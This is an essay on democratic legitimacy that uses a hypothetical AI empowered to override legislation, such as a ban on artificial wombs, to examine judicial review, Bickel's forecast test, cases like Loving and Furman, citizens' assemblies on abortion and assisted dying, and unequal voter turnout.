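Suppose a country argues about artificial wombs for a dozen years and then votes 55% to 45% to ban them, and an AI with the powers of a supreme court lifts the ban. This would be a moral override if the AI acted because it judged the ban unjust to women who cannot safely carry a child, and a predictive override if it acted because it predicted that in fifteen years most voters would want artificial wombs licensed.

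A moral override depends on the AI being right about morality. Defenders of such an override can point to majorities that endorsed grave wrongs, but they still have to explain why being right would entitle the AI to rule.

A predictive override is in one respect harder to defend than replacement, though it looks more democratic because the AI appeals only to the public's own opinion. Replacement settles a question that society has not yet decided, while a predictive override overturns a decision people have made in favour of one they have not made. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, quoted in Rice (2023), rejected the idea that judges should anticipate "the future development of popular opinion". The 55% are the majority of the people who live under the law now, and future voters can lift the ban themselves when they become the majority.

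### Bickel's forecast test

Bickel held that the Supreme Court should declare as law only those principles that would gain general assent in a "rather immediate foreseeable future". This standard restrains judges as well as encouraging them, because a judge who was certain that a principle was right would still have to hold back if the public was unlikely to come to accept it.

By 1970 Bickel had become more sceptical. In Rice's account, he argued that the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren, which had ended school segregation, "placed [a] bet on the future" and counted on events to vindicate it. Rice knows of no Supreme Court majority that has openly claimed to do this, but individual judges have made such predictions, often in dissent. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan predicted that *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation, would prove as "pernicious" as the *Dred Scott*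 decision of 1857, which had denied that Black Americans could be citizens. His prediction was borne out decades later.

Rice thinks judges should make more predictions of this sort. Judges already condemn past rulings as shameful, so it would be odd to forbid them to ask whether their own will look shameful later. A ruling that the public comes to abhor will probably not last, but it will hurt people in the meantime. Rice adds that judges must respect clear legal texts, that few cases are suitable, and that a prediction should supplement legal reasoning. A court should not declare today that animals have a constitutional right not to be slaughtered for food, even if later generations might agree.

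One objection is that judges are bad at predicting what society will come to accept. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the task required "poetic sensibilities with which judges are rarely endowed". Judges also tend to predict that their own side will win. Between 2003 and 2014, at least eight judges wrote that later generations would be ashamed of bans on same-sex marriage. Others predicted that later generations would be ashamed of abortion, including one who compared *Roe v. Wade* to the Nuremberg Laws. An accurate AI would be free of this bias and could apply Bickel's test better than any judge.

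The judge J. Skelly Wright raised a more basic objection when he wrote that the test of the justices' work must be "goodness, not a cynically defined success". Rice replies that once a society has firmly settled a moral question, people stop distinguishing between goodness and success. People probably do talk that way, but that doesn't show they are right. A country that permanently came to accept compulsory sterilisation would also see no difference between the two.

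### *Loving v. Virginia*

In 1958 Richard Loving, a white man, and Mildred Jeter, a woman of Black and Native American descent, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a crime. A judge suspended their one-year prison sentences on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. In 1967 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and with it the bans in 15 other states. The justices based their decision on the constitutional rights to equal protection and due process, not on a forecast of society's moral verdict.

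Public approval of interracial marriage grew slowly. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958 and 20% in 1968, when nearly three-quarters disapproved. Approval did not pass 50% until the 1990s, and it reached 94% in 2021. By this measure, general assent to *Loving* took about thirty years, which is too long to count as the immediate future. But people can accept a law without liking what it permits. In the General Social Survey of 1972, only about four in ten white respondents still wanted laws against interracial marriage. So whether *Loving* passes Bickel's test depends on whether assent means approving of interracial marriage or not wanting it banned.

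The ruling may also have helped produce the assent. It let couples marry openly in states that had prosecuted them, and gave their neighbours time to get used to it. But approval was already rising, and 14 states had repealed their bans in the 15 years before the decision. Nobody can observe an America in which the Lovings lost, so we don't know how much of the later change would have happened anyway. The same would be true if an AI lifted the ban on artificial wombs and support then climbed to 70%. The AI would have predicted correctly, but children born from the wombs, and their grateful parents, might have caused some of the rise in support.

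Most people admire *Loving* for overriding the majority on moral grounds, not because the public later came to agree with it. If three-quarters of Americans still disapproved of interracial marriage, the decision's admirers would conclude that the public was wrong.

### *Furman v. Georgia*

The death penalty seemed to be heading the same way as bans on interracial marriage. *Disorder in the Court* (Burt, 1987) recounts how the Supreme Court cited opinion polls in a 1968 case about jury selection. Support for capital punishment had fallen from 51% in 1960 to 42% in 1966, when 47% opposed it, and the Court called those in favor "a distinct and dwindling minority".

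Four years later, in *Furman v. Georgia*, the Court struck down the death penalty as states then administered it. Steiker and Steiker (2026) explain in *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* that each of the five justices in the majority wrote separately, and the pivotal opinions objected to how rare and random death sentences were. Rice cites a biography of one justice which reports that the Court thought capital punishment was "on the wane" and needed only a "nudge". Sarat writes in *Recapturing the Spirit of Furman* that many campaigners saw the ruling as the second-to-last step towards abolition.

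Writing about earlier cases in *Alexander Bickel's 'Death Penalty Litigation'*, Bickel doubted that courts would declare the death penalty unconstitutional outright, but thought that a win on narrower grounds would end it "almost as surely and effectively". *Furman* was such a win, but by 1976 at least 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and the Court upheld laws of the new type that year. Gallup found that support for the death penalty rose from 50% in March 1972, a few months before the ruling, to 57% that November, 66% in 1976 and 80% in 1994.

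*Furman* failed badly as a forecast of assent, but the ruling may have contributed to that failure. Some voters and legislators resented it, although rising crime would probably have increased support for the death penalty anyway. *Courting Abolition* suggests that the courts may also have contributed by continuing to regulate the penalty, which seems to have made it more acceptable at first. Perhaps the penalty would have faded if judges had left it alone, but the evidence for that is weak. The penalty seemed to be dying out when executions stopped after June 1967, but they stopped partly because lawyers had persuaded courts to halt them.

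The forecast might still come true. *Abolition in Waiting* describes a later decline in public support for the death penalty, and by 2024 support had fallen to 53% in Gallup's polling. But Lerner points out that Western intellectuals have been predicting the end of capital punishment for more than 250 years. A forecast with no deadline can never be proven wrong, so an AI that overrode the public's verdict would have to say when it expected the public to agree.

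In 2003, Steiker and Steiker predicted what would become of the American death penalty by 2022, the fiftieth anniversary of *Furman*, and they have since checked that forecast.

| | Predicted in 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executions per year in the decade before 2022 | 54 | 27 |
| States abolishing the penalty, 2003–2022 | 5 | 11 |
| New death sentences | A modest fall | A fall from 151 in 2003 to 21 in 2022 |
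| Supreme Court | Abolition for ordinary crimes | No abolition, and less prospect of it than in 2003 |

They were right that use of the death penalty would decline, but it declined much faster than they expected. They had not foreseen how much better defence lawyers would get at persuading juries to spare defendants, or how hard it would become to carry out lethal injections. They were wrong about the Court, partly because of the close presidential election of 2016. They won't make another forecast now, because use of the penalty is falling while the justices seem ready to loosen the limits on it.

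Sealed forecasts would test an AI without changing any laws. But even a good record would not show that the AI could predict how people react to being overruled, and the optimists of 1972 misjudged that reaction.

### Replies to the counter-majoritarian difficulty

Ely's own answer, in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), was that judges should act as referees who keep political competition open by protecting free speech and the right to vote. They should also protect minorities whom prejudice excludes from the bargaining through which other groups gain a share of power. Otherwise they should defer to the majority. *Loving* fits this theory well, because Virginia had long used devices such as the poll tax to keep Black citizens from voting.

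A referee of this kind would not need to predict where opinion was heading. If the government had jailed campaigners for artificial wombs before the vote, an AI referee could repair the country's deliberation, without replacing it, by annulling the ban and ordering a new vote.

Ely assumed that judges make better referees than politicians because they have secure jobs and don't face elections. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) dispute this in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, arguing that judges have ideological loyalties even if they have no personal stake, and that people disagree ideologically about which arrangements are more democratic. The second problem would apply fully to an AI, because someone would have to train it to recognise a fair process, and parties that disagree about voting rules would disagree about the training.

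Ronald Dworkin denied that judicial review always conflicts with democracy. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), he argued that a majority has a claim to govern only if the community treats every member with equal concern and respect. Rights that secure this treatment are conditions of democracy, so a court that correctly enforces one against a majority does not make the community less democratic. A ban on artificial wombs that applied only to unmarried women might violate such a condition.

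This defence of moral overrides depends heavily on the word "correctly". Dworkin thought a country should give the final say to whichever institution is most likely to identify these conditions correctly and get people to comply with them. An AI that understood equality better than judges do might therefore qualify, if people would obey it. Dworkin's theory does not support predictive overrides. If a law treats everyone as equals, the fact that voters will dislike it in fifteen years does not make it undemocratic now.

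Other writers doubt that courts defy majorities very often. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the Supreme Court is never out of line for long with the majorities that control national lawmaking. A new justice had joined it every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in a four-year term. Friedman emphasises public opinion instead. In his reading, Bickel understood that the Court and the public are in a dialogue, and that people will ignore or challenge the justices if they profoundly disagree with them. After *Furman*, the public objected and the Court gave way. A contributor to the same symposium on SCOTUSblog adds that Bickel greatly overestimated how democratic the rest of the American system is.

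These observations about courts are reassuring, though the justices' current distance from the declining use of the death penalty shows that a court and the public can diverge. But a court that seldom departs from majority opinion can offer unpopular minorities only limited protection. The observations are also reassuring about an AI only if the public has comparable ways to correct it when it departs from public opinion.

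### Waldron's case against judicial review

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 2006 that courts should not be able to strike down legislation in a healthy democracy. He restricted the argument to societies that meet four conditions:

1. Their democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote.
2. Their courts also work reasonably well.
3. Most people and most officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
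4. People nevertheless disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron thinks it is unclear whether judges or legislators protect rights better in such a society, so he uses fairness rather than results to settle who should decide. A citizen who opposed a law can ask why her opinion did not prevail. If a legislature passed it, the answer is that she had an equal vote for her representative, and more representatives disagreed with her than agreed. If judges imposed it, she had no such say. Judges disagree about rights as much as everyone else does, and they too settle the matter by majority vote.

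Virginia under segregation failed Waldron's conditions, so *Loving* is not a counterexample to his argument. The imagined country that spent a dozen years arguing about artificial wombs would probably meet them, and his objection about fairness would apply to an AI there at least as strongly as to nine judges.

Waldron's claim that results are evenly balanced may not carry over to AI. If an AI were much better than legislators at identifying rights, results would favour the AI, and his argument would need fairness to outweigh them. His fourth condition helps him here, because people who disagree about whether there is a right to use an artificial womb would also disagree about whether an AI that recognised one was correct. It would therefore be hard to establish that the AI was better in a way that both sides accepted.

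### Giving the legislature the last word

Waldron mainly objected to strong review, in which a court's decision stands unless people amend the constitution or the court reverses itself. Some countries have weaker forms. Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, though not the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Quebec used the clause in 2019 to shield a law that stops some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work.

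In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets senior judges declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, but the statute remains in force. In 2016 the High Court made such a declaration about surrogacy law, which let couples but not single people apply to become the legal parents of a child carried by a surrogate. Parliament approved a change, which took effect in January 2019. But when a Scottish court declared in 2007 that the ban on voting by prisoners was incompatible, MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban.

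Both models would give elected representatives the final decision over an AI, but they differ in what happens if representatives do nothing. On the British model, the ban on artificial wombs would stay in force until Parliament changed it. On the Canadian model, an AI could lift the ban, and clinics could open unless Parliament restored it. A government with a small majority might never have the time or the political will to do so, in which case the AI's decision would stand.

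Canada's five-year limit would have one advantage for predictive overrides, because each renewal would test the prediction. If Parliament restored the ban and renewed it in 2040, 2045 and 2050, the claim that voters were about to change their minds would seem less plausible with each renewal.

### Where the analogy with judges fails

The president nominates each American justice and the Senate confirms or rejects the choice, which explains Dahl's finding. A parliament could likewise choose an AI system and set a date for replacing it. But a company would probably have trained the system, and legislators would find it harder to judge its moral outlook than that of a nominee with a 30-year career.

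Judges also give reasons that others can criticize and later courts can reject. Bickel valued the Court partly as a teacher, and Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* gave later readers an argument as well as a prediction. An AI that overrides a majority on moral grounds can write reasons, though they may not be what produced its decision. If it overrides the majority based on a prediction, its only reason is that opponents will eventually change their minds, which gives them no reason to do so now. If the AI also published the arguments it expected to persuade opponents, it would be natural to let people hear those arguments and vote again.

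The U.S. Supreme Court has only nine justices, who disagree with one another and decide a limited number of cases that other people bring to them. Copies of one AI model could review every statute in a country in an afternoon and make the same mistake in all of them. Judges also retire and die, so those who defend an error eventually leave the court. A government could replace an AI much faster, which is useful if the AI is bad but dangerous if the government merely dislikes its answers.

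Finally, the people can overrule judges by amending the constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment reversed *Dred Scott* on citizenship in 1868, and the Sixteenth, in 1913, reversed a decision that had blocked a federal income tax. Amendment is slow and difficult, but judges have to apply the new text once it passes. An amendment would not bind an AI with the power of predictive override in the same way. If citizens amended the constitution to restore their ban on artificial wombs, the AI could predict that they would come to regret the amendment too, and override it.

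## Citizens' assemblies on contested moral questions

A citizens' assembly is a closer precedent for a predicted verdict than a court is, because its members are drawn from the public, while judges are remote from the public they overrule. Supporters often treat an assembly's recommendation as a guide to what everyone would conclude after studying the question, even though very few people take part.

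### How an assembly works

A parliament or minister usually sets the question. Organisers invite people at random, and most decline. From the rest, organisers choose a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Some also balance opinions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Final evaluation report for assisted dying project* (2025) explains that the 30 members of its citizens' jury, as small assemblies are usually called, reflected England's demographic mix and range of attitudes.

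Members spend several days or weekends hearing from experts, campaigners and people with direct experience. They discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a facilitator, and then vote. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, who only answer the organisers' questions, assembly members write joint recommendations and may help to draft the ballot. At the Irish assembly's last weekend on abortion, members had to agree on the issues and the precise wording before they voted, according to *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017). The recommendations then go to politicians, who can legislate, call a referendum or do nothing.

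### Ireland in 2018 and 2024

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which guaranteed the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Abortion was already a crime, but the amendment stopped parliament from legalising it in most cases without another referendum. Few politicians wanted to reopen the subject. In 2016 parliament handed it to an assembly of 99 residents, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy.

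The members voted by secret ballot in April 2017, at their fifth and last weekend on the subject. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% opposed keeping the amendment as it stood. The members preferred to replace it rather than delete it, and wanted parliament to have the power to legislate. In a further ballot, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the most popular limit among them was 12 weeks.

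The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" and wanted a parliamentary committee to investigate how it had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The committee backed reform, and on 25 May 2018 voters repealed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may therefore have done more to give politicians the confidence to hold a referendum than to change voters' minds.

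Another Irish assembly, on gender equality, reported in 2021. It recommended that the constitution protect families not based on marriage, and that an article about a woman's "life within the home" be replaced with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government put its own versions of both changes to voters on 8 March 2024. Voters rejected both, with 67.7% against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment.

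Voters never saw the assembly's wording. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care, and some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. The defeat therefore shows the risk of treating the assembly's recommendations as the country's consent to whatever ministers drafted, but it doesn't prove that the assembly misjudged the public.

### France's convention on the end of life

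In 2022 the French government asked a convention of 184 residents whether the rules on end-of-life care suited every situation patients faced. They met over nine weekends at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body in Paris. In February 2023, 84% voted that the rules did not suit every situation. On a separate question, 75% wanted to open access to active assistance in dying and 19% did not, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*.

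By April, support for assisted dying had reached 76%, but the supporters disagreed about the method. CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) records that 39.9% of members wanted patients to be able to choose between assisted suicide, in which they take the drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which a clinician gives it. Another 28.2% wanted assisted suicide to be the rule and euthanasia an exception. Although 23.2% opposed both, 92% of members approved the final report. In demnext's *Where are the citizens in the UK's debate on assisted dying?*, a member explained that opponents of some measures had voted for the report "because we felt that we were really listened to".

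Parliament took three more years to adopt the present law. The National Assembly first passed it in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, senators tabled about 365 amendments at their first reading and 750 at their second, and rejected the bill both times. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that after a third rejection and a failed attempt at compromise, the National Assembly adopted it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions.

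Right-wing and far-right members of parliament had asked for a referendum on the end of life, but the Constitutional Council ruled in June that the subject fell outside the procedure they had used, according to LCP's *Fin de vie* (2026). On 14 August the Council upheld the assisted dying law with three reservations, which AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) summarises. If a patient is under legal protection, the doctor must take account of what the guardian says. Nobody may force pharmacists to prepare or supply the lethal drug. A private institution may refuse to allow assisted dying on its premises if the practice plainly conflicts with its mission, provided the patient can get it elsewhere.

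Reuters' *French parliament adopts landmark assisted-dying bill* (2026) reports that a doctor or nurse may give the drug only if the patient is physically unable to take it. The law is therefore closer to what 28.2% of the convention wanted than to what 39.9% wanted. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert à l'ouverture du chantier* reports that when the members delivered their report, the president of the National Assembly, Yaël Braun-Pivet, told them that their statements were "notre boussole" (our compass). Revel and Pénigaud use the same image for AI-made summaries of opinion. The deputies did treat the convention much like a compass, following its general direction but deciding the details of the law themselves.

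### Jersey, England and the missing public

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, gave its citizens' jury on assisted dying an official role early on. A minister promised the jury after a public consultation in 2019 (Ost, 2026, *The value of Citizens' Juries on assisted dying*). In 2021, 23 islanders met ten times, and 78% of them agreed that the island should permit assisted dying in some circumstances. After more consultation and an ethical review, the island's parliament passed an assisted dying law by 32 votes to 16 in February 2026, and the government expects the service to start in late 2027 (Curphey, 2026, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*).

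England also had a jury on assisted dying, run by the Nuffield Council in 2024. Of the 28 members who voted at the end, 20 favoured changing the law. But Parliament had not asked for the jury, so MPs did not have to respond to it. The House of Commons passed an assisted dying bill by 314 to 291 in 2025, but the bill ran out of time in the House of Lords. Supporters reintroduced it almost unchanged, and the Commons rejected it by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026).

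The defeat was partly due to who voted. Mullock (2026), in *Comment*, notes that 37 Labour MPs who had supported the bill in 2025 did not do so again. She also criticises the bill for leaving many details, such as where assisted deaths would take place and who would provide them, until after Parliament had approved the principle.

Some observers, including the Institute for Government in *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026), think England did not properly engage the public on assisted dying. Before the vote, Box and Chambaere (2026) suggested in *Can Westminster learn from Jersey’s Assisted Dying Law?* that supporters start again with a process like Jersey's, partly to answer the complaint that they were rushing.

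In *It must be MPs not a citizens assembly that makes the decision*, the Conservative MP Jack Rankin (2024) says he thinks more assemblies would make things worse. He calls juries on assisted dying "always hopelessly one-sided" and the French convention's question loaded. He points out that few people think end-of-life care is adequate anywhere, but they need not want assisted dying as the remedy. He is right that the 84% vote shows little about assisted dying. But the French members voted on assisted dying separately, and nearly a fifth of them said no, so the opening question hadn't settled the answer for them. His worry that organisers can bias an assembly through the choice of question and witnesses is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to whoever sets up a forecast.

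### A jury on a new option

Abortion and assisted dying are old questions, and most people come to an assembly with at least a rough opinion on them. Editing the genes of human embryos is a newer question, more like artificial gestation. In September 2022 Wellcome Connecting Science, a British education and outreach programme, brought 21 people together near Cambridge for four days. They discussed whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions, and a majority thought it should in some circumstances.

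Every member of this jury had personal experience of a genetic condition, in themselves or their family. There was good reason to choose them, because they know what such conditions are like to live with, and some people who have one see embryo editing as a judgement on lives like theirs. But they were not a cross-section of the country, so nobody can infer from their vote how the general public would have voted. Similarly, if an AI were asked to predict "the jury's verdict" on artificial wombs, someone would need to specify whether the jurors were members of the general public or women who have had dangerous pregnancies.

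### How well assemblies predict decisions

A government might treat an assembly purely as a forecast of the verdict the country will reach. By that standard the record is mixed.

| | Assembly or jury | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | 87% against keeping the amendment as it stood | 66% of voters for repeal |
| Ireland, family and care | For constitutional change on both | 68% and 74% of voters against |
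| France, assisted dying | 76% for | 55% of deputies for |
| Jersey, assisted dying | 78% for | 67% of members for |
| England, assisted dying | 71% for | 51% of MPs against in 2026 |

The later decision was always less favourable to change. With so few cases, that could be chance, or people who have spent weeks studying a problem may be readier than others to change the law. The voters and politicians were also answering somewhat different questions. The share of Irish members who opposed restricting a woman's reasons for an abortion, 64%, was very close to the referendum result, while the 87% was 21 points above it.

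The English jury may have reflected public opinion better than it predicted Parliament's vote, since British polls have long found a clear majority for assisted dying. Even a perfect forecast of public opinion would have been wrong about the vote in September 2026. One MP, Janet Daby, told the Commons that nightmares about death had prompted her to change sides.

### Why strangers chosen by lottery might bind everyone else

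France has about 53 million adults, so each had roughly a one in 290,000 chance of being selected for the convention. The rest neither attended nor chose those who did. If the convention's recommendation had automatically become law, everyone else would have needed some reason to accept it.

Landemore, who sat on the convention's governance committee, defends choosing members by lottery in her book *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections give everyone a vote but tend to favor candidates who are confident, well connected and good at campaigning. A lottery gives shy and busy people the same chance of power as everybody else, and frequent rotation spreads that power among more people. She would also let people outside the assembly propose laws and force referendums. In her view, citizens need not pick the members individually if a majority has approved the system that picks them.

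Assemblies would spread power widely only if there were a great many of them. If France held ten conventions of this size every year, a person would have about a one in 500 chance of taking part over 60 years of adult life. Landemore could reply that the chances are equal, and that an ordinary person's chance of becoming a deputy is hardly better. Local assemblies would also improve the odds.

Lafont thinks that binding assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly. She objected to deliberative polls because the rest of the public has not been persuaded, and in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she adds that an assembly's members come to resemble the public less as they deliberate. By the last weekend they have heard dozens of witnesses and many have changed their minds, so they are better informed but less like the people they represent. A Catholic nurse who reads that 76% of the convention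 supported assisted dying cannot tell whether she would have ended up among the 76% or the 23%. If she defers because the members included people like her, those people may have come to disagree with her.

Supporters of lotteries answer that citizens already defer to parliaments, whose members also hear evidence that the public doesn't. Lafont replies that voters choose a party whose general outlook they share and can remove it if it disappoints them, whereas assembly members have made no commitments to the public and return to private life when the assembly ends.

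Her contrast is weakest on moral questions, where parties often let their legislators vote as they like. The British government stayed neutral on assisted dying, so people who voted Labour in 2024 could infer little from the party label about how their MPs would vote in 2026. But they can still write to their MPs and vote for someone else next time.

An intermediate view is that assemblies should advise. Lafont accepts much of this view. She thinks an assembly could show the public that current policy would not survive careful discussion, or draw attention to an issue that politicians are neglecting. Nobody has to obey a recommendation, so the members do not need a right to rule, but politicians can take only the parts they like. Ost acknowledges that juries' recommendations often have little measurable effect on policy, and thinks lawmakers must be committed to using them. However, a parliament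 that committed itself to adopting whatever a jury proposed would be accepting Landemore's position.

### A real assembly and a predicted one

Suppose a country decides to settle its policy on artificial gestation by having 99 residents deliberate over nine weekends and adopting whatever they recommend. An AI correctly predicts that they would recommend licences for women who cannot safely carry a child, so the minister cancels the assembly and adopts the predicted recommendation. Anyone who would have accepted the assembly's rules cannot object that most citizens took no part, since the assembly would also have left most of them out.

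Accuracy isn't a reason to prefer an assembly to an accurate AI prediction either, because a random sample can misrepresent the country. If the whole country would split 55% to 45% in favour after deliberating, a random group of 99 would have a majority opposed in about 16% of cases. For a group of 23, the size of Jersey's jury, the figure is about 31%. An AI that could predict the considered opinion of the whole country would avoid this sampling error. No current system has shown that it can, and the six models that simulated South Korea's reactor panel all got its majority wrong. But anyone who grants that a forecast might be accurate still faces the difficulty of defending assemblies on grounds of accuracy.

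Unlike an AI prediction, an assembly would mean that 99 people had actually weighed the matter, and some would have changed their minds. One member of the English jury told Ost's colleagues that she had "never been consulted about anything that mattered before". Taking part is a real benefit to those 99 people, but it cannot by itself explain why millions of others should obey.

On Landemore's argument, the real members matter more. Before the draw, each citizen had an equal chance of deciding, whereas a forecast gives nobody any chance. A defender of replacement could say that no chance for anyone is also equal. Answering this requires the claim that sharing power matters as well as equality, which is close to Lovett and Zuehl's claim about authorship, though a chance of one in several hundred thousand is a very small share.

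Assembly members can also accept the process after losing, which a forecast cannot do for them. In the French convention, 23% of members opposed assisted dying but 92% approved the final report, so most of the opponents must have voted for it. An AI might have predicted their acceptance, but the prediction would not have meant that anyone had accepted anything, just as predicting that someone will say yes to a marriage proposal does not make them engaged. The opponents' acceptance binds only themselves, though it gives outsiders who share their views some evidence that the discussion was fair.

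Public reasons do less to distinguish a real convention from an accurate AI prediction of one. The convention produced a 170-page report that citizens could read and argue with. An accurate AI could publish the report the convention would have written, and an argument for licensing clinics is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Real members can add that an argument changed their minds, but if the AI had a good record of predicting past assemblies, its prediction that the argument would change people's minds would be evidence too.

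Parliaments are more answerable to voters than either assemblies or models. Voters cannot dismiss an assembly's members or a model, so they would have to blame the minister who adopted the result. An assembly has an advantage over a model when organisers cheat, because people in the room may notice and complain. In 2018 it emerged that a recruiter had filled seven vacancies on the Irish assembly through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had joined after the votes on abortion, and journalists and officials needed no technical knowledge to understand what had gone wrong. A comparable fault in a model's training data could go unnoticed.

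The last candidate is a later referendum. It answers Lafont's objection, because no Irish citizen had to defer to the assembly in 2018. Each could read its recommendations, ignore them and vote. But it gives no reason to prefer a real assembly to a predicted one. A government could publish an AI's forecast of what an assembly would say about artificial wombs and put the proposal to a referendum, and the rules would still get their authority from the voters. Voters could also reject the proposal, as Irish voters rejected the care amendment by three to one in 2024.

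## Unequal participation and whose voice a prediction carries

Fewer than half of the Irish electorate voted in 2024 when the care amendment was rejected by three to one. Critics can use low turnout against the whole argument from procedural legitimacy. If educated, well-off and confident people dominate a dozen years of debate about artificial wombs, the verdict is mostly theirs, and it lacks the authority supposed to come from a society deciding for itself. An AI could give everybody's opinion the same weight, so its prediction might treat citizens more equally than the real process would.

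### Who votes

When the Netherlands stopped requiring people to go to the polls in 1970, turnout at the next election fell more among the least educated than among the most educated. *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout* (Lijphart, 1998) reports that turnout in 1967 ranged from 93% in the least educated of five groups to about 97% in the two most educated. Once voting was voluntary, about 70% of the two least educated groups voted, compared with 87% of the most educated. Lijphart likens such gaps to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes, and asks why everyone now rejects that proposal as undemocratic but tolerates turnout gaps that have the same effect.

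Some recent turnout gaps are wider. In the 2024 American presidential election, 82.5% of people with an advanced degree voted, compared with 52.5% of high school graduates, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). The housing charity NLIHC reported in *New Census Data Reveal Voter Turnout Disparities in 2022 Midterm Elections* (2023) that turnout in the 2022 midterms was 67% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those below $20,000.

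In Britain's 2024 general election, turnout was 11 percentage points higher among graduates than non-graduates, according to *Revealed* (2025), an analysis of survey data by the think tank IPPR. Left Foot Forward's *Experts warn of rising election turnout inequality* (2025) reports an equal gap between the highest and lowest earners. In the 1960s, turnout differences between social groups were negligible, according to IPPR's *Next election is set to be most unequal for over 60 years*.

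Unequal turnout changes the result only if voters and non-voters want different things. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans who had not voted in 2024 whom they would have chosen; 44% said Donald Trump and 40% said Kamala Harris. Full turnout would probably have made little difference to the margin. In 2020, non-voters preferred Joe Biden to Trump by 46% to 35%, so full turnout would probably have increased Biden's lead.

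Lijphart distrusts surveys of this kind because he thinks people whom no party has tried to mobilise may not have worked out what they want. He thinks a deliberative poll would be a better guide to their preferences. If he is right, even finding out what nonvoters want requires predicting what they would think after deliberating.

### When turnout reverses the verdict

Suppose a country votes on whether to license artificial wombs. Group A is 70% of the population, and 40% of its members are in favour. Group B is the other 30%, and 65% of its members are in favour. If everyone votes, support is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 65% = 47.5%, and the proposal fails.

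Now suppose that half of group A votes and 90% of group B does. Group A casts 35 votes for every 100 people in the country, 14 of them in favour. Group B casts 27, about 17.6 of them in favour. Support is 31.6 out of 62 votes, or 50.9%, and the licence passes although nobody has changed their mind.

The table applies some of the real turnout gaps to these two invented groups.

| Turnout taken from | Group A | Group B | Support for the licence |
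|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1967, by education | 93% | 97% | 47.7% |
| Netherlands, after 1970, by education | 70% | 87% | 48.7% |
| United States, 2024, by education | 52.5% | 82.5% | 50.1% |
| United States, 2022, by income | 33% | 67% | 51.6% |

The licence passes only if group B's turnout is more than about 1.56 times group A's. Both American gaps are large enough for that, but the Dutch gap is not. The American figures compare only people at opposite ends of the scale, though, so a real electorate would be less lopsided. Opinion also has to be closely divided for the turnout gap to change the result. If only 30% of group A were in favour, the licence would fail even with turnout of 50% in group A and 90% in group B.

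### Whose opinions policy follows

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. They compared each proposal's support among middle-income and high-income people with whether it was adopted within four years. They concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy. If so, a real verdict on artificial wombs would reflect what affluent people want, however many people voted.

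Later research has weakened this conclusion. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reexamined the same proposals. The rich and the middle class agreed on 90% of them and disagreed on only 185, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Branham, quoted in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, said it was "basically a coin flip" who won when they disagreed.

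Income groups usually want similar policies, so Gilens tried to separate their influence by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. More recently, Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

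An invented example shows how. Among proposals the affluent like more than the poor do, those with 20% support among the poor become law 30% of the time, and those with 40% support become law 40% of the time. Among proposals the poor like more, those with 40% support among the poor become law 20% of the time, and those with 60% support become law 30% of the time. Within each set, a proposal does better when more poor people support it. But when the sets are combined, with equal numbers of all four kinds of proposal, the average chance is 30% at every level of support, so the opinions of the poor appear to make no difference.

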